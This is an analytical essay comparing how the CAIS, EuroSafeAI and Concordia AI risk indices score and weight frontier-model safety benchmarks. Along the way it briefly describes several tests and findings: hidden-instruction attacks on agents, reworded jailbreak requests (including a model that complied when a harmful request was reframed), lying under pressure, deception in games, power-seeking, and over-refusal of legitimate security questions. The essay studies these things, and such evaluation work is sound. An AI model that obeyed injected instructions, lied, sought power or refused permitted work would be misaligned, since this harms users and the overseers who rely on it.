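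The Center for AI Safety describes this test a little differently, as a measure of how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions, but wrong answers almost certainly raise the risk score as much as helpful ones. Five of the eight models that the Future of Life Institute listed in late 2025 scored exactly 100. That is plausible as the share of questions a model attempts, but hardly as the share it gets right, since even expert virologists get most VCT questions wrong.

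Agent Red Teaming tests AI agents, models that act through software tools. Attackers try to make the agent leak confidential information or disobey its instructions, sometimes by hiding commands in material the agent reads. The score behaves like an attack success rate, so it does not need to be inverted.

MASK tests whether a model will lie under pressure. It compares the model's statements with its apparent beliefs, so an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie. CAIS reports MASK as a lying rate, so lower is better. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports the same benchmark with higher scores for more honest models. Anyone comparing MASK figures from the two sources would have to invert one set first.

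Two tests use text-based games. CAIS takes its deception measure from Machiavelli, which puts models through 30 games with various goals, and its harm measure from TextQuests, which records wantonly harmful acts in adventure games. Both scores rise with risk, so neither needs inverting. Their scale is less clear. A count of deceptive acts must be divided by something to fit between 0 and 100, and neither the CAIS newsletter nor the Future of Life Institute's description gives the divisor, so a Machiavelli score of 56 doesn't necessarily mean deception in 56% of situations.

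Ability may also affect the TextQuests score. A model that explores a whole adventure game has more chances to harm someone than one that gets stuck in the opening scene. If the score doesn't adjust for progress, better players could look more dangerous because they get further.

The last test, miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, is the only one of the six that depends directly on how many questions a model answers correctly. The exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from more than 100 disciplines. The score is a calibration error, so it does not need to be inverted.

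### Does knowing more improve calibration?

With answers grouped by stated confidence, the usual calibration error is:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

A common variant, usually used for Humanity's Last Exam, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. Both versions give the same result when a model's stated confidence is always the same.

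Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer but gets only 10% right, an error of 80 points. If a more capable successor gets 40% right with the same stated confidence, the error falls to 50. Because the Risk Index averages six tests, this 30-point drop lowers it by 5 points, even though the model's stated confidence hasn't changed. For a model that always gives 100% confidence, the error is 100 minus its accuracy, so the calibration test measures only how many answers it gets wrong.

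A model with low accuracy can still be well calibrated. One that gets 10% of answers right and states 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If its accuracy rose to 40% and its stated confidence stayed the same, its error would rise to 30. Higher accuracy at the same stated confidence therefore reduces the error of an overconfident model and increases that of an underconfident one.

Overconfidence seems to be usual on this exam. Some models in the CAIS lists have errors of 80 or more, which underconfidence can't produce in a model that gets most questions wrong. The error fell for all seven companies with a model in both the late 2025 and May 2026 lists, by 20 points on average. The newer models may know more or state their confidence more cautiously, and the score doesn't show which. For this test at least, the drop weakens the claim that results on the six tests don't improve automatically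 with capability.

### The ranking in May 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reprints CAIS scores as they stood on 15 May 2026. The table lists the eight scored models by average score.

| Model | Average | VCT refusal set | Agent Red Teaming | Exam miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
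| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 90.1 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 98.4 | 75.8 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 56.3 | 99.5 | none | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 99.5 | 68.0 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 69.3 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

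Claude Opus 4.7 has the best score on this list, but its 34.8 is slightly worse than the 33.6 its predecessor Opus 4.5 scored at launch. The 1.2-point difference could easily be noise, so it is weak evidence that the newer model is riskier.

Alibaba's Qwen model has no Agent Red Teaming score, so its average covers only the other five tests. Agent Red Teaming is one of the tests on which models score worst, so leaving it out probably makes Qwen's average look better. Qwen would need an attack success rate below 64.5% to stay ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on a six-test average, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 scored that low. If Qwen scored 87.2%, as the older Qwen3-Max did in late 2025, its average would be 61.5 and it would drop from fifth to seventh.

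### Which tests separate the models

Each test has one sixth of the weight, but a test on which every model scored 50 would not affect the ranking. A test's influence depends on how widely its scores vary and whether they rise and fall with the total. One way to measure this influence is to divide the covariance between the test's scores and the six-test total by the variance of the total. Covariance measures how much two sets of numbers vary together. The resulting shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

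The next table applies this calculation to the eight models from late 2025 and to the seven from May 2026 that have all six scores.

| Test | Range, late 2025 | Share of the variation | Range, May 2026 | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT refusal set | 31.5 to 100 | 36% | 42.3 to 100 | 30% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 40.0 to 90.6 | 29% | 41.5 to 90.9 | 23% |
| MASK | 3.9 to 50.3 | 24% | 9.9 to 58.6 | 19% |
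| Exam miscalibration | 50.0 to 89.6 | 15% | 28.1 to 80.5 | 22% |
| Machiavelli | 56.0 to 83.9 | −1% | 52.0 to 66.1 | 4% |
| TextQuests Harm | 13.1 to 30.4 | −2% | 3.9 to 26.2 | 1% |

The two game tests have a third of the weight but account for only about 6% of the variation in total scores in May 2026. In late 2025 their shares were slightly negative, because models that scored high on them tended, if anything, to have lower totals. With only seven or eight models, the exact percentages could shift a lot if the group changed.

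Refusing virology questions makes the largest difference, mostly because of a few models. In each list, five of the eight models scored above 98, so the test adds nearly the same 16 or 17 points to their averages. The other three gain a large advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points, and the VCT refusal set accounts for 6.95 of them ((84.0 − 42.3) / 6).

For the six companies with complete scores in both lists, the average fell from 56.9 to 49.4, but most of this apparent improvement in safety came from two tests. Exam miscalibration accounts for 3.3 of the 7.5 points and Machiavelli for 3.1, while Agent Red Teaming and the virology questions account for about 0.3 each. These figures therefore show little progress on jailbreaks and bioweapons. The two lists also don't always compare equivalent models from the same company (Anthropic's entry went from a Sonnet model to an Opus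 model), and any change in how CAIS ran a test between the two dates would look like a change in the models.

### The case for a plain average

A plain average is easy to check. Averaging the component scores reproduces all 15 complete averages in the two Future of Life Institute reports, to within rounding. A reader who disagrees with CAIS about which harms matter can reweight the six numbers in a few minutes.

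The Center for AI Safety also runs the models itself, which it says makes the comparisons "apples-to-apples". If developers supplied their own results for behaviour tests, differences in prompts and settings could easily outweigh differences between models.

CAIS averages the scores without rescaling them relative to the other models tested, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' results. Min-max rescaling or z-scores would give the six tests more equal influence but lose that stability. Machiavelli scores also spanned only 14 points in May 2026, and stretching them to fill the whole scale would make a gap of a few points there count as much as a far larger gap in scores for refusing virology questions.

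If some models answer nearly every hazardous question and others refuse more than half, a risk score should probably reflect that difference, so a wide spread is not a defect in itself.

### The case against equal weights

I think the strongest objection to a plain average is that the six tests concern very unequal harms. A model that helps someone troubleshoot work on a dangerous virus could contribute to many deaths, while a model that robs a shopkeeper in a text adventure harms nobody directly. The game may provide useful evidence of how the model might behave elsewhere, but it is hard to see why a one-point drop on one test should offset a one-point rise on the other.

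xAI's Grok 4.3 ranks third and DeepSeek V4 Pro seventh, even though attacks on Grok succeeded 90.1% of the time, almost as often as attacks on DeepSeek. Grok's refusals of virology questions account for most of the difference, but its unusually low TextQuests score also helps. That score is about 17 points below the average of the other seven models, which lowers its Risk Index by 2.9 points. Refusing 17 more of every 100 hazardous virology questions would lower a model's index by the same amount. Grok's predecessor had the worst TextQuests score in the late 2025 list, at 30.4, so an evaluator would want to know what changed before relying much on the new score.

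Nobody has established the right weights for the six tests, and weights based on guesses about deaths would be easy to dispute. But equal weights also imply a judgement about how the harms compare, and differences in the widths of the tests' score ranges change the effective weights in ways nobody chose. CAIS could keep the plain average as its headline figure and publish a few alternatives beside it, such as one that gives the virology questions and Agent Red Teaming half the total weight.

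Also, none of the index's six tests penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused all the virology questions would score a perfect 0 on that test, even if most of the people asking were vaccine researchers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that takes both kinds of mistake into account, helping with a harmful request and turning down a harmless one. Four of its five evaluations are public, and the fifth is the company's own.

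The Risk Index barely measures hazardous capability. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score 100 on the virology questions, even though one may give much better answers than the other. Claude's low score mostly reflects its refusals and resistance to pressure rather than its knowledge.

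## The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index: reversed tests left out and an adjustable weight for capability

EuroSafeAI, a research group that tests language models against European legal and human-rights standards, released its Systemic Risk Index in September 2026. The index shows results from a test of hazardous knowledge and a test of over-refusal, both of which the CAIS average leaves out, but it doesn't count either towards a model's grade. Readers can use a slider to set how much general ability lowers a model's score.

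The index takes its four categories from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the four risks that the Code identifies as systemic by default: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. EuroSafeAI sorted 19 public benchmarks, with 1,188 test items, into these categories and ran 18 models on them.

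The benchmarks match the systemic risks in the Code only loosely. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure those risks. EuroSafeAI accepts that sorting the benchmarks takes judgement and that experts may disagree about which provide the best evidence.

Despite the index's name, a higher score means a safer model. Claude Sonnet 5 averages 87.85 out of 100, which converts to a risk value of 1 − 0.8785, or about 0.12.

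### Where the weight goes

The published company scores are consistent with simple averaging at each level. Anthropic's cyber score of 73.3 is the mean of its scores on three cyber tests (93.8, 52.6 and 73.4), and its overall score of 73.5 is the mean of its four category scores.

This weights the tests very unequally because the categories differ in size. Loss of control has only one graded test, which makes up a quarter of the overall score. It uses forced-choice questions to test whether a model seeks power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems over the people running it. Harmful manipulation has 11 graded tests, each worth about 2.3% of the overall score. A one-point gain on the power-seeking questions therefore offsets an 11-point drop on SocialHarmBench, which tests whether a model will produce harmful political content.

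Several of the manipulation tests measure a model's attitudes, such as how far it agrees with statements from a mid-century scale of authoritarian personality, or how its approval of democratic leaders compares with its approval of autocratic ones. These tests appear to come from the group's earlier work, since EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index built on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful requests. A model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence that it would manipulate a population, though a model with authoritarian leanings might nudge its users towards the same views.

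### Altered prompts and simulated deployments

EuroSafeAI runs each benchmark in its original wording but leaves those results out of the grade. The questions may have been in a model's training data, or its developer's filters may recognise them, and either would make the model look safer than it is.

The graded results come from altered versions. Some alterations paraphrase the prompt, switch it between formal and casual language, or turn a request to do something into a question about how to do it. Another adds a follow-up asking the tested model whether it is sure of its answer. Finally, the language model Hermes 4 70B, which EuroSafeAI chose partly because it rarely refuses, writes a simulated deployment around the request. This deployment consists of 500 to 1,000 words of instructions for the tested model, up to 1,500 words of background documents, and the request, reworded to fit the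 scenario.

In one published example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. It began to comply when the same request came from a fictional consultant to a government, with meeting notes attached. EuroSafeAI tells Hermes not to write any rules of conduct into these scenarios, because an instruction to behave ethically would reveal the expected answer. But the instructions in this example tell the model to work without ethical constraints, which pushes it toward unethical behavior. Some apparent failures under realistic conditions may therefore come from the model following an instruction that few real companies would write.

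Rewording alone changed no model's average score by more than 3.5 points, so memorisation probably wasn't inflating the scores much. The deployments had larger effects, in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86.68 on the reworded prompts and 93.15 in the deployments, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 68.97 to 51.52. The headline average gives the two sets equal weight, but scores vary more between models in the deployments, so the deployments have more influence on the ranking.

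Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. Both come from the companies that lead the index, so EuroSafeAI's check of their grades against human ones is important. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On about 95 answers, two human graders agreed with each other at 0.82, with GPT at 0.78 and with Claude at 0.79. Agreement was lower on manipulation, at 0.66 between people and GPT. The loss-of-control figure is perfect but is based on only five answers.

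### Average and worst case

The dashboard can show either an average or a worst case. The average uses all the altered versions of an item to estimate how the model usually behaves. The worst case keeps only the model's lowest result on each item and then averages over the items, so a model that refuses four versions of a request and complies with the fifth is scored only on the fifth.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
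|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 | 16.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.25 | 30.79 | 29.46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | 28.59 |

All 18 models score lower in the worst case, by 14 to 37 points, but most keep roughly the same rank. The clearest exception is Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, which practically ties with Gemma and Qwen on the average but is more than 13 points behind both in the worst case. Its failures are spread over more of the items, so it would be much easier to get round by rephrasing a request.

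The main argument for using the worst case is that a malicious user can reword a request and try again, and needs only one success. The average is closer to what an ordinary user sees. An evaluator concerned with weapons would probably prefer the worst case, while one concerned with political bias in everyday answers might prefer the average.

Some of the fall, though, comes simply from taking the worst result across several versions. A model that behaves safely 95% of the time and fails at random would have a worst-case score of 77 over five versions (0.95⁵ = 0.774) and 60 over ten. Adding versions can only lower the score, so worst-case figures from two indices aren't comparable unless their sets of versions are equally demanding. Claude Sonnet 5's failures don't look random. If every result is treated as a pass or a fail, random failures at its average rate would have given it about 52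 over five versions, but it scored 73. It seems to fail repeatedly on some items and behave safely on the rest.

Mistakes in the altered prompts also matter more in the worst case. A human judge, who didn't know how the models had answered, compared 96 altered prompts with their originals and found that 83% kept the original harm. The share was 92% for cyber offence but only 67% for manipulation, where four of the eight paraphrases and four of the eight changes between formal and casual language failed the check.

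If an alteration accidentally makes a request harmless, the model will reasonably help, and the worst-case score then counts that help as a failure for the whole item. An alteration that makes the request more blatant distorts the score less, because a refusal there can't cancel a failure elsewhere. At the error rates the audit found for paraphrases, changes of formality and deployments, about 42% of items would have at least one faulty version among those three if the mistakes were independent. Not every fault makes a request milder, but the worst-case scores are probably somewhat too harsh, especially on manipulation.

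The order of companies still looks fairly robust. In the worst case, the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Google, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The CAIS list of May 2026 has the same order, except that it omits Meta and swaps Google and Alibaba, and Alibaba's CAIS average lacked a test. The two indices share no tests and mostly used different models, so both probably reflect something stable about how these companies train their models to refuse.

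### The three diagnostic tests

EuroSafeAI labels three benchmarks "diagnostic" and shows their results without counting them. The scores in the table are worst-case figures for whole companies.

| Test | What lowers the score | Lowest company | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | A correct answer about weapons | DeepSeek, 1.2 | Meta, 9.9 |
| InjecAgent | Obeying an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output | Meta, 31.5 | Anthropic, 99.5 |
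| MITRE False Refusal | Refusing a legitimate security question | Anthropic, 54.6 | Mistral, 98.8 |

The stated reason for leaving them out is that they don't reflect the risk their category is meant to measure. In InjecAgent, for example, the model is the victim of an attack through hidden instructions, whereas the Code's cyber category is about enabling more people to carry out attacks. CAIS, by contrast, gives a sixth of its index to Agent Red Teaming, which includes hidden instructions of this kind. EuroSafeAI's exclusion follows from how the Code defines the category, but a hijacked agent can still do real damage.

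WMDP is the index's only benchmark on which a correct answer lowers the safety score. Every company scores below 10 on it, so counting it would lower all their overall scores by similar amounts and do little to distinguish them. Anthropic and Mistral both score 8.1 on WMDP, but on the two graded CBRN tests, which use direct requests for dangerous help, Anthropic averages 85.7 and Mistral 9.4. Both companies' models can answer questions about the material, but Mistral's are much more likely to provide it when asked for dangerous help.

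Leaving WMDP out makes the CBRN score easier to interpret, because it then describes behaviour. But the score also doesn't measure what a model could contribute if somebody got past its refusals. Ability still affects some of the graded tests indirectly. SOSBench, another set of dangerous CBRN requests, penalises an answer only if it leaves the user more capable than general knowledge would, and CySecBench treats a complete answer with working code as the worst case. A weak model that tries to help but produces nonsense can therefore look safe on these tests. AgentHarm avoids this by counting whether the model agrees to the job, whether or not it could finish it.

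EuroSafeAI points out that a model that refuses to write any code at all would look perfectly safe on cyber offence, which is a good reason to display MITRE False Refusal. The reason not to grade it is that turning away an honest network administrator doesn't help an attacker. Across the nine companies, the ranking on this test is almost the reverse of the ranking on the graded cyber tests (rank correlation −0.90). Averaging the two would cancel out much of what each one measures and put xAI ahead of Anthropic in the cyber category.

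Scale AI made a similar compromise with its FORTRESS leaderboard, which shows each model's rate of refusing harmless requests in brackets but ranks models only by how often they produce harmful content. Readers can see over-refusal in both the index and the leaderboard.

### How the worst case moves the chance floor

The index scores WMDP in reverse, so a model that guesses every answer gets about 25% right and earns about 75 for safety. To score 100, it would have to systematically avoid the right answers.

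In the worst case, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version wrongly. With five versions and a fresh guess each time, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or 0.237, so the same guessing model now scores about 24. Its dashboard grade would drop from a B+ to a D− because five guesses give it more chances to pick the right answer.

A real model that picks a wrong option for a question will often pick it again when the wording changes, and if it always did so, the floor would stay at 75. This makes it hard to tell from a reversed test score how much a model knows. Suppose Meta's models know some of the answers and guess the rest. With a score of 9.9, they would not know 13% of the answers if their guesses never change (9.9 / 75), or 42% if they guess afresh every time (9.9 / 23.7). An evaluator could narrow this range by checking how often the models repeat their wrong answers.

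The over-refusal score has the same weakness. Anthropic's 54.6 could mean that its models refuse the same 45% of legitimate security questions every time, or that they refuse a different 11% or so each time, since 0.886⁵ is about 0.546. Security professionals would find the models nearly useless for some jobs in the first case and mildly annoying in the second.

The problem extends beyond the ungraded tests. The power-seeking test accounts for a quarter of the overall score, and if its questions offer two options each, a model choosing at random would score 50 on one version of the questions but only about 3 across five.

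### The capability slider

Having kept hazardous knowledge out of the grade, EuroSafeAI lets readers bring in general ability instead. The slider sets a capability weight w between 0 and 1, and the score becomes:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score and c is its capability score, both out of 100. When w = 0, the formula returns s. When w = 1, it returns 100 − c, so the least capable model ranks first regardless of safety. For values of w in between, it returns a weighted geometric mean of s and 100 − c. This mean multiplies the two values instead of adding them, so a very low value of either lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average.

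The capability scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company's *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 38 at maximum effort, and its *Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B* gives the Llama model an estimated 7. Combining these scores with the models' average safety scores, 87.85 and 72.42, gives the following results.

| Capability weight | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
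|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.25 | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| 0.50 | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 93.0 |

Claude starts 15 points ahead and ends 31 behind. The order flips where the two scores are equal, and taking logarithms of the formula gives the exact weight:

w = ln(87.85 / 72.42) / [ln(87.85 / 72.42) + ln(93 / 62)] = 0.193 / (0.193 + 0.405) = 0.32

Claude ranks as safer than Llama when the slider is below 0.32, and the ranking reverses above that. An ordinary weighted average of s and 100 − c would reverse the ranking at 0.33, so the geometric mean isn't responsible for the reversal. The inputs matter much more than the type of average, as the next table shows.

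| Safety scores | Capability scores (Claude, Llama) | Weight at which the order flips |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 38, 7 | 0.32 |
| Average | 32, 7 (Claude at high effort) | 0.38 |
| Average | 45, 5 (invented) | 0.26 |
| Average | 72, 13 (stretched so that the best model gets 100) | 0.15 |
| Worst case | 38, 7 | 0.64 |

Switching from the average to the worst case doubles the flip point, because Llama loses much more of its safety score. The effort setting also matters, so the capability score should come from the same setting as the safety tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (High)* gives the model a capability score of 32 at the setting below its maximum.

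The stretched scores in the table show what would happen if an evaluator rescaled capability to use the whole scale. On the version of the Intelligence Index that EuroSafeAI used, the best models scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis, so the evaluator would multiply every score by 100/53. The best models would then have c = 100 and 100 − c = 0. Since zero raised to any positive power is zero, their overall score would be zero at any capability weight above 0, however safely they behaved. A model one point behind them on the original index would have 100 − c = 1.9, and with a safety score of 90 and a capability weight of 0.1, its overall score would be about 61. Leaving c unstretched avoids this problem for now, because the best models still have 100 − c = 47.

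Unstretched scores, however, depend on how hard the tests are. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53 at its release in June 2026. The model's score has since dropped to 38 because Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones. At a capability weight of 0.5, that revision alone would raise the model's safety rating from 64 to 74. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, which uses yet another set of tests, so anyone who reruns the index needs to record which version supplied c.

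General ability is also a rough measure of the ability to cause harm. The Intelligence Index covers office work, coding, general knowledge and science, and some of what it rewards is good for safety. In the version that EuroSafeAI used, 5% of the weight goes to not making up answers. Another 5% goes to a test of office automation that gives no marks for a task if the model violates a guardrail. The slider lowers a model's safety score for improvement on either. But the Intelligence Index still separates the strongest models, which WMDP no longer does.

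More fundamentally, the formula penalises capability even in a model that never misbehaves. At w = 0.5, a model with a perfect safety score of 100 and a capability score of 53 gets 68.6, while a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 7 gets 74.7. If harm comes from failures, and capability makes each failure worse, it would be more natural to multiply the failure rate by capability. A model that never failed would then have zero risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would still rank as riskier than Llama in the comparison above, because its 12% failure rate multiplied by its capability score of 38 gives 4.6, while Llama's 28% multiplied by 7 gives 1.9.

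EuroSafeAI could reply that no benchmark establishes perfect safety, so a penalty for capability allows for the chance that someone finds a new way past a model's refusals. The slider lets each reader decide how large that penalty should be. This seems better than fixing a weight that nobody could justify, provided that readers notice how much the results depend on the weight they choose.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a European Commission collection, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. If the triggers work as thresholds, an evaluator could ask for stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain level of capability, without deciding how many points of capability offset a point of safety.

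### What users understood

EuroSafeAI asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements about it on a five-point scale. The table shows how many people gave a rating of 4 or 5.

| Statement, in short | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| It is clear whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 |
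| I understand how changing the capability weight affects the ranking | 16 |
| I understand how the capability weights are determined | 14 |
| One score is not enough to conclude that an organisation is safe | 12 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

The direction of the score was the easiest thing to explain, and almost nobody was confused by a "risk index" on which high scores are good. The score's limits were much harder to explain. Half of the people who said they understood what the score represents did not say they understood what it leaves out. These are people's own reports, and EuroSafeAI didn't test whether anyone could read a ranking correctly. Some of the 16 people who felt they understood the slider might be surprised that moving it from 0.3 to 0.35 makes a small model from 2024 look safer than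 Claude Sonnet 5.

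## Concordia AI's risk monitoring: capability and safety scored separately

Concordia AI counts WMDP and other tests of hazardous capability in a separate score, whereas EuroSafeAI shows a model's WMDP result but doesn't count it. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each of four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

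### The tests behind the two scores

The Capability Score comes from hazardous-capability tests and the Safety Score from behaviour tests. Within each score, a higher result means the same direction of risk on every test, so Concordia AI doesn't have to invert anything until it combines the two scores. The table lists the main tests, with results from the first report.

| Test | What the model faces | Score | Result, 2025 Q3 |
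|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Four-option questions on cyberattacks | Capability | Top score up from 68.9 to 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Software flaws to exploit | Capability | Top score up from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Exercises from hacking competitions | Capability | Top score up from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Biology protocols to troubleshoot | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
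| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Questions on DNA and protein sequences | Capability | Top score 71.5, human experts 79 |
| SciKnowEval | Harmful biology requests | Safety | 40% of models refused over 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Harmful biology requests | Safety | 15% of models refused over 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Harmful chemistry requests | Safety | 30% of models refused over 80% |
| StrongReject | 31 jailbreak methods | Safety | 40% of models scored above 80 |
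| MASK | Pressure to lie | Safety | Four models scored above 80 |

The two biology refusal tests produced quite different results. On SciKnowEval, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, while on SOSBench-Bio, 35% refused fewer than a fifth. A biology Safety Score therefore depends a good deal on how much weight each test gets.

Concordia AI combines a model's Capability Score and Safety Score in each domain into a Risk Index. Readers can't recalculate the index from its summary of the 2025 results, because the summary doesn't give the formula or explain how several test results become one score. It also doesn't specify whether the scores are corrected for guessing. On WMDP-Cyber, the top raw score rose by 28%, but after correction for the 25% expected by chance, it rose by 44%, from 58.5 to 84.0.

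The missing formula matters even more when one model scores higher than another on both capability and safety. Three invented models and two simple formulas, neither of them Concordia AI's, illustrate this. The first formula averages capability with inverted safety (100 minus the Safety Score). The second treats inverted safety as a failure rate and multiplies capability by it.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Average | Product |
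|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60.0 | 27 |
| B | 55 | 40 | 57.5 | 33 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 45.0 | 20 |

The average ranks A as the riskiest model, while the product ranks B as the riskiest. Under both rules, risk rises with capability and falls with safety, so that requirement alone doesn't determine the order.

### The Risk Pareto Frontier

Concordia AI also presents the two scores without merging them. Its Risk Pareto Frontier is the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Economists normally use a Pareto frontier to identify the best available options, but this one identifies the riskiest combinations of the two scores.

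Of the three invented models, B is more capable and less safe than C. B is therefore the riskier of the two however capability and safety are weighted, and C is not on the frontier. A is more capable than B but also safer, so both are on the frontier, which does not rank one above the other.

To rank A against B, an evaluator must decide how many points of safety make up for one point of capability. EuroSafeAI's slider sets this trade-off with a geometric mean of safety and inverse capability. With a weighted average of capability and inverted safety, A is riskier than B only if capability gets more than 46% of the weight. The frontier doesn't require this choice, but the Risk Index does, because giving each model a single number ranks every pair.

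Rescaling the scores also doesn't change the frontier, as long as the models stay in the same order on each score. Stretching the Capability Score so that the best model gets 100 would change most averages but not the frontier. However, someone still has to decide how to weight CyBench relative to WMDP-Cyber within the Capability Score, and a different weighting could move a model on or off the frontier.

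The frontier contains the riskiest model under any index that rises with capability and falls with safety, so it works well as a shortlist for closer testing. But it isn't a list of the most dangerous models. The most capable model is always on it, however well it behaves, and so is the least safe one, even if it is too weak to help anyone. A model off the frontier can also be riskier than one on it. In an average that gives capability only 10% of the weight, C scores 41 and A scores 36, although only A is on the frontier.

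The frontier can depend too much on small score differences. If B scored 50.1 on capability instead of 55, it would still keep C off the frontier, even though rerunning the tests might easily reverse a gap of 0.1. Not ranking one model above another when their scores are within the margin of error would make the frontier larger but more trustworthy.

### A year of record highs

Concordia AI found that the cumulative maximum of the Risk Index, the highest value any model had reached so far, rose in all four domains over the year to the 2025 report. It rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control.

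These percentages don't show which domain's risk rose the most, because they depend on the starting values. An index that goes from 20 to 30 rises by 50%, while one that goes from 60 to 70 rises by 17%, though both gain 10 points. The percentages also depend on where zero is set on the scale, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures in the OECD manual.

A cumulative maximum also can't fall when models become less risky, as DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models did in the cyber, biological and chemical domains after becoming riskier early in the year. This is reasonable for models that anyone can download, because a dangerous version stays in circulation after its developer releases a safer one. It suits hosted models less well, since a company can withdraw or repair them.

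Testing more models also raises the maximum by chance. Suppose every model had the same true index and the measurements had a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 20 results would then be about 5.6 points too high on average, and the highest of 50 about 6.7 points too high. This difference of about 1 point is too small to explain a 50% rise unless the index started very low, but it could account for part of a smaller rise.

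Large differences between developers are also not visible in the records. The Risk Index stayed low in every domain throughout the year for the GPT and Claude families, but rose sharply for Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan family in biology. Only Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. CAIS and EuroSafeAI also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first using largely different tests, which makes this result easier to believe.

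Top cyber scores rose by 66% on the vulnerability test and 60% on CyBench, but the highest Risk Index rose by only 31%. This may be because some of the models best at hacking also refuse most harmful requests, so they don't have the highest Risk Index. The Capability Score may also include tests on which models improved less.

The loss-of-control figure is the largest of the four, but it probably has the weakest link to the harm it is meant to indicate. Concordia AI treats low honesty scores on MASK as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. On this test, 30% of models scored below 50. But a model that lies under pressure in a test would still need other abilities and motives to escape human control.

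Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. If capability multiplies the harm from each failure, their safety needed to improve to keep risk the same. For example, a model with a capability score of 40 and a Safety Score of 70 has a failure rate of 0.30, and multiplying capability by failure rate gives 12. If its successor scores 60 on capability and the same on safety, the result rises to 18. To keep it at 12, the successor would need a Safety Score of 80, which means a third fewer failures.

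Concordia AI adds that most models on the Risk Pareto Frontier are reasoning models. This isn't really separate evidence, because a group with much higher capability and similar safety will by definition fill most of the frontier. The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, since reasoning models tend to be newer.

Safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to the headline Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, used to announce the platform's report for that quarter. Separate domain scores show such a split, which an average can hide. If safety rose by 12 points in three domains and not at all in the fourth, the average over the four would still rise by 9.

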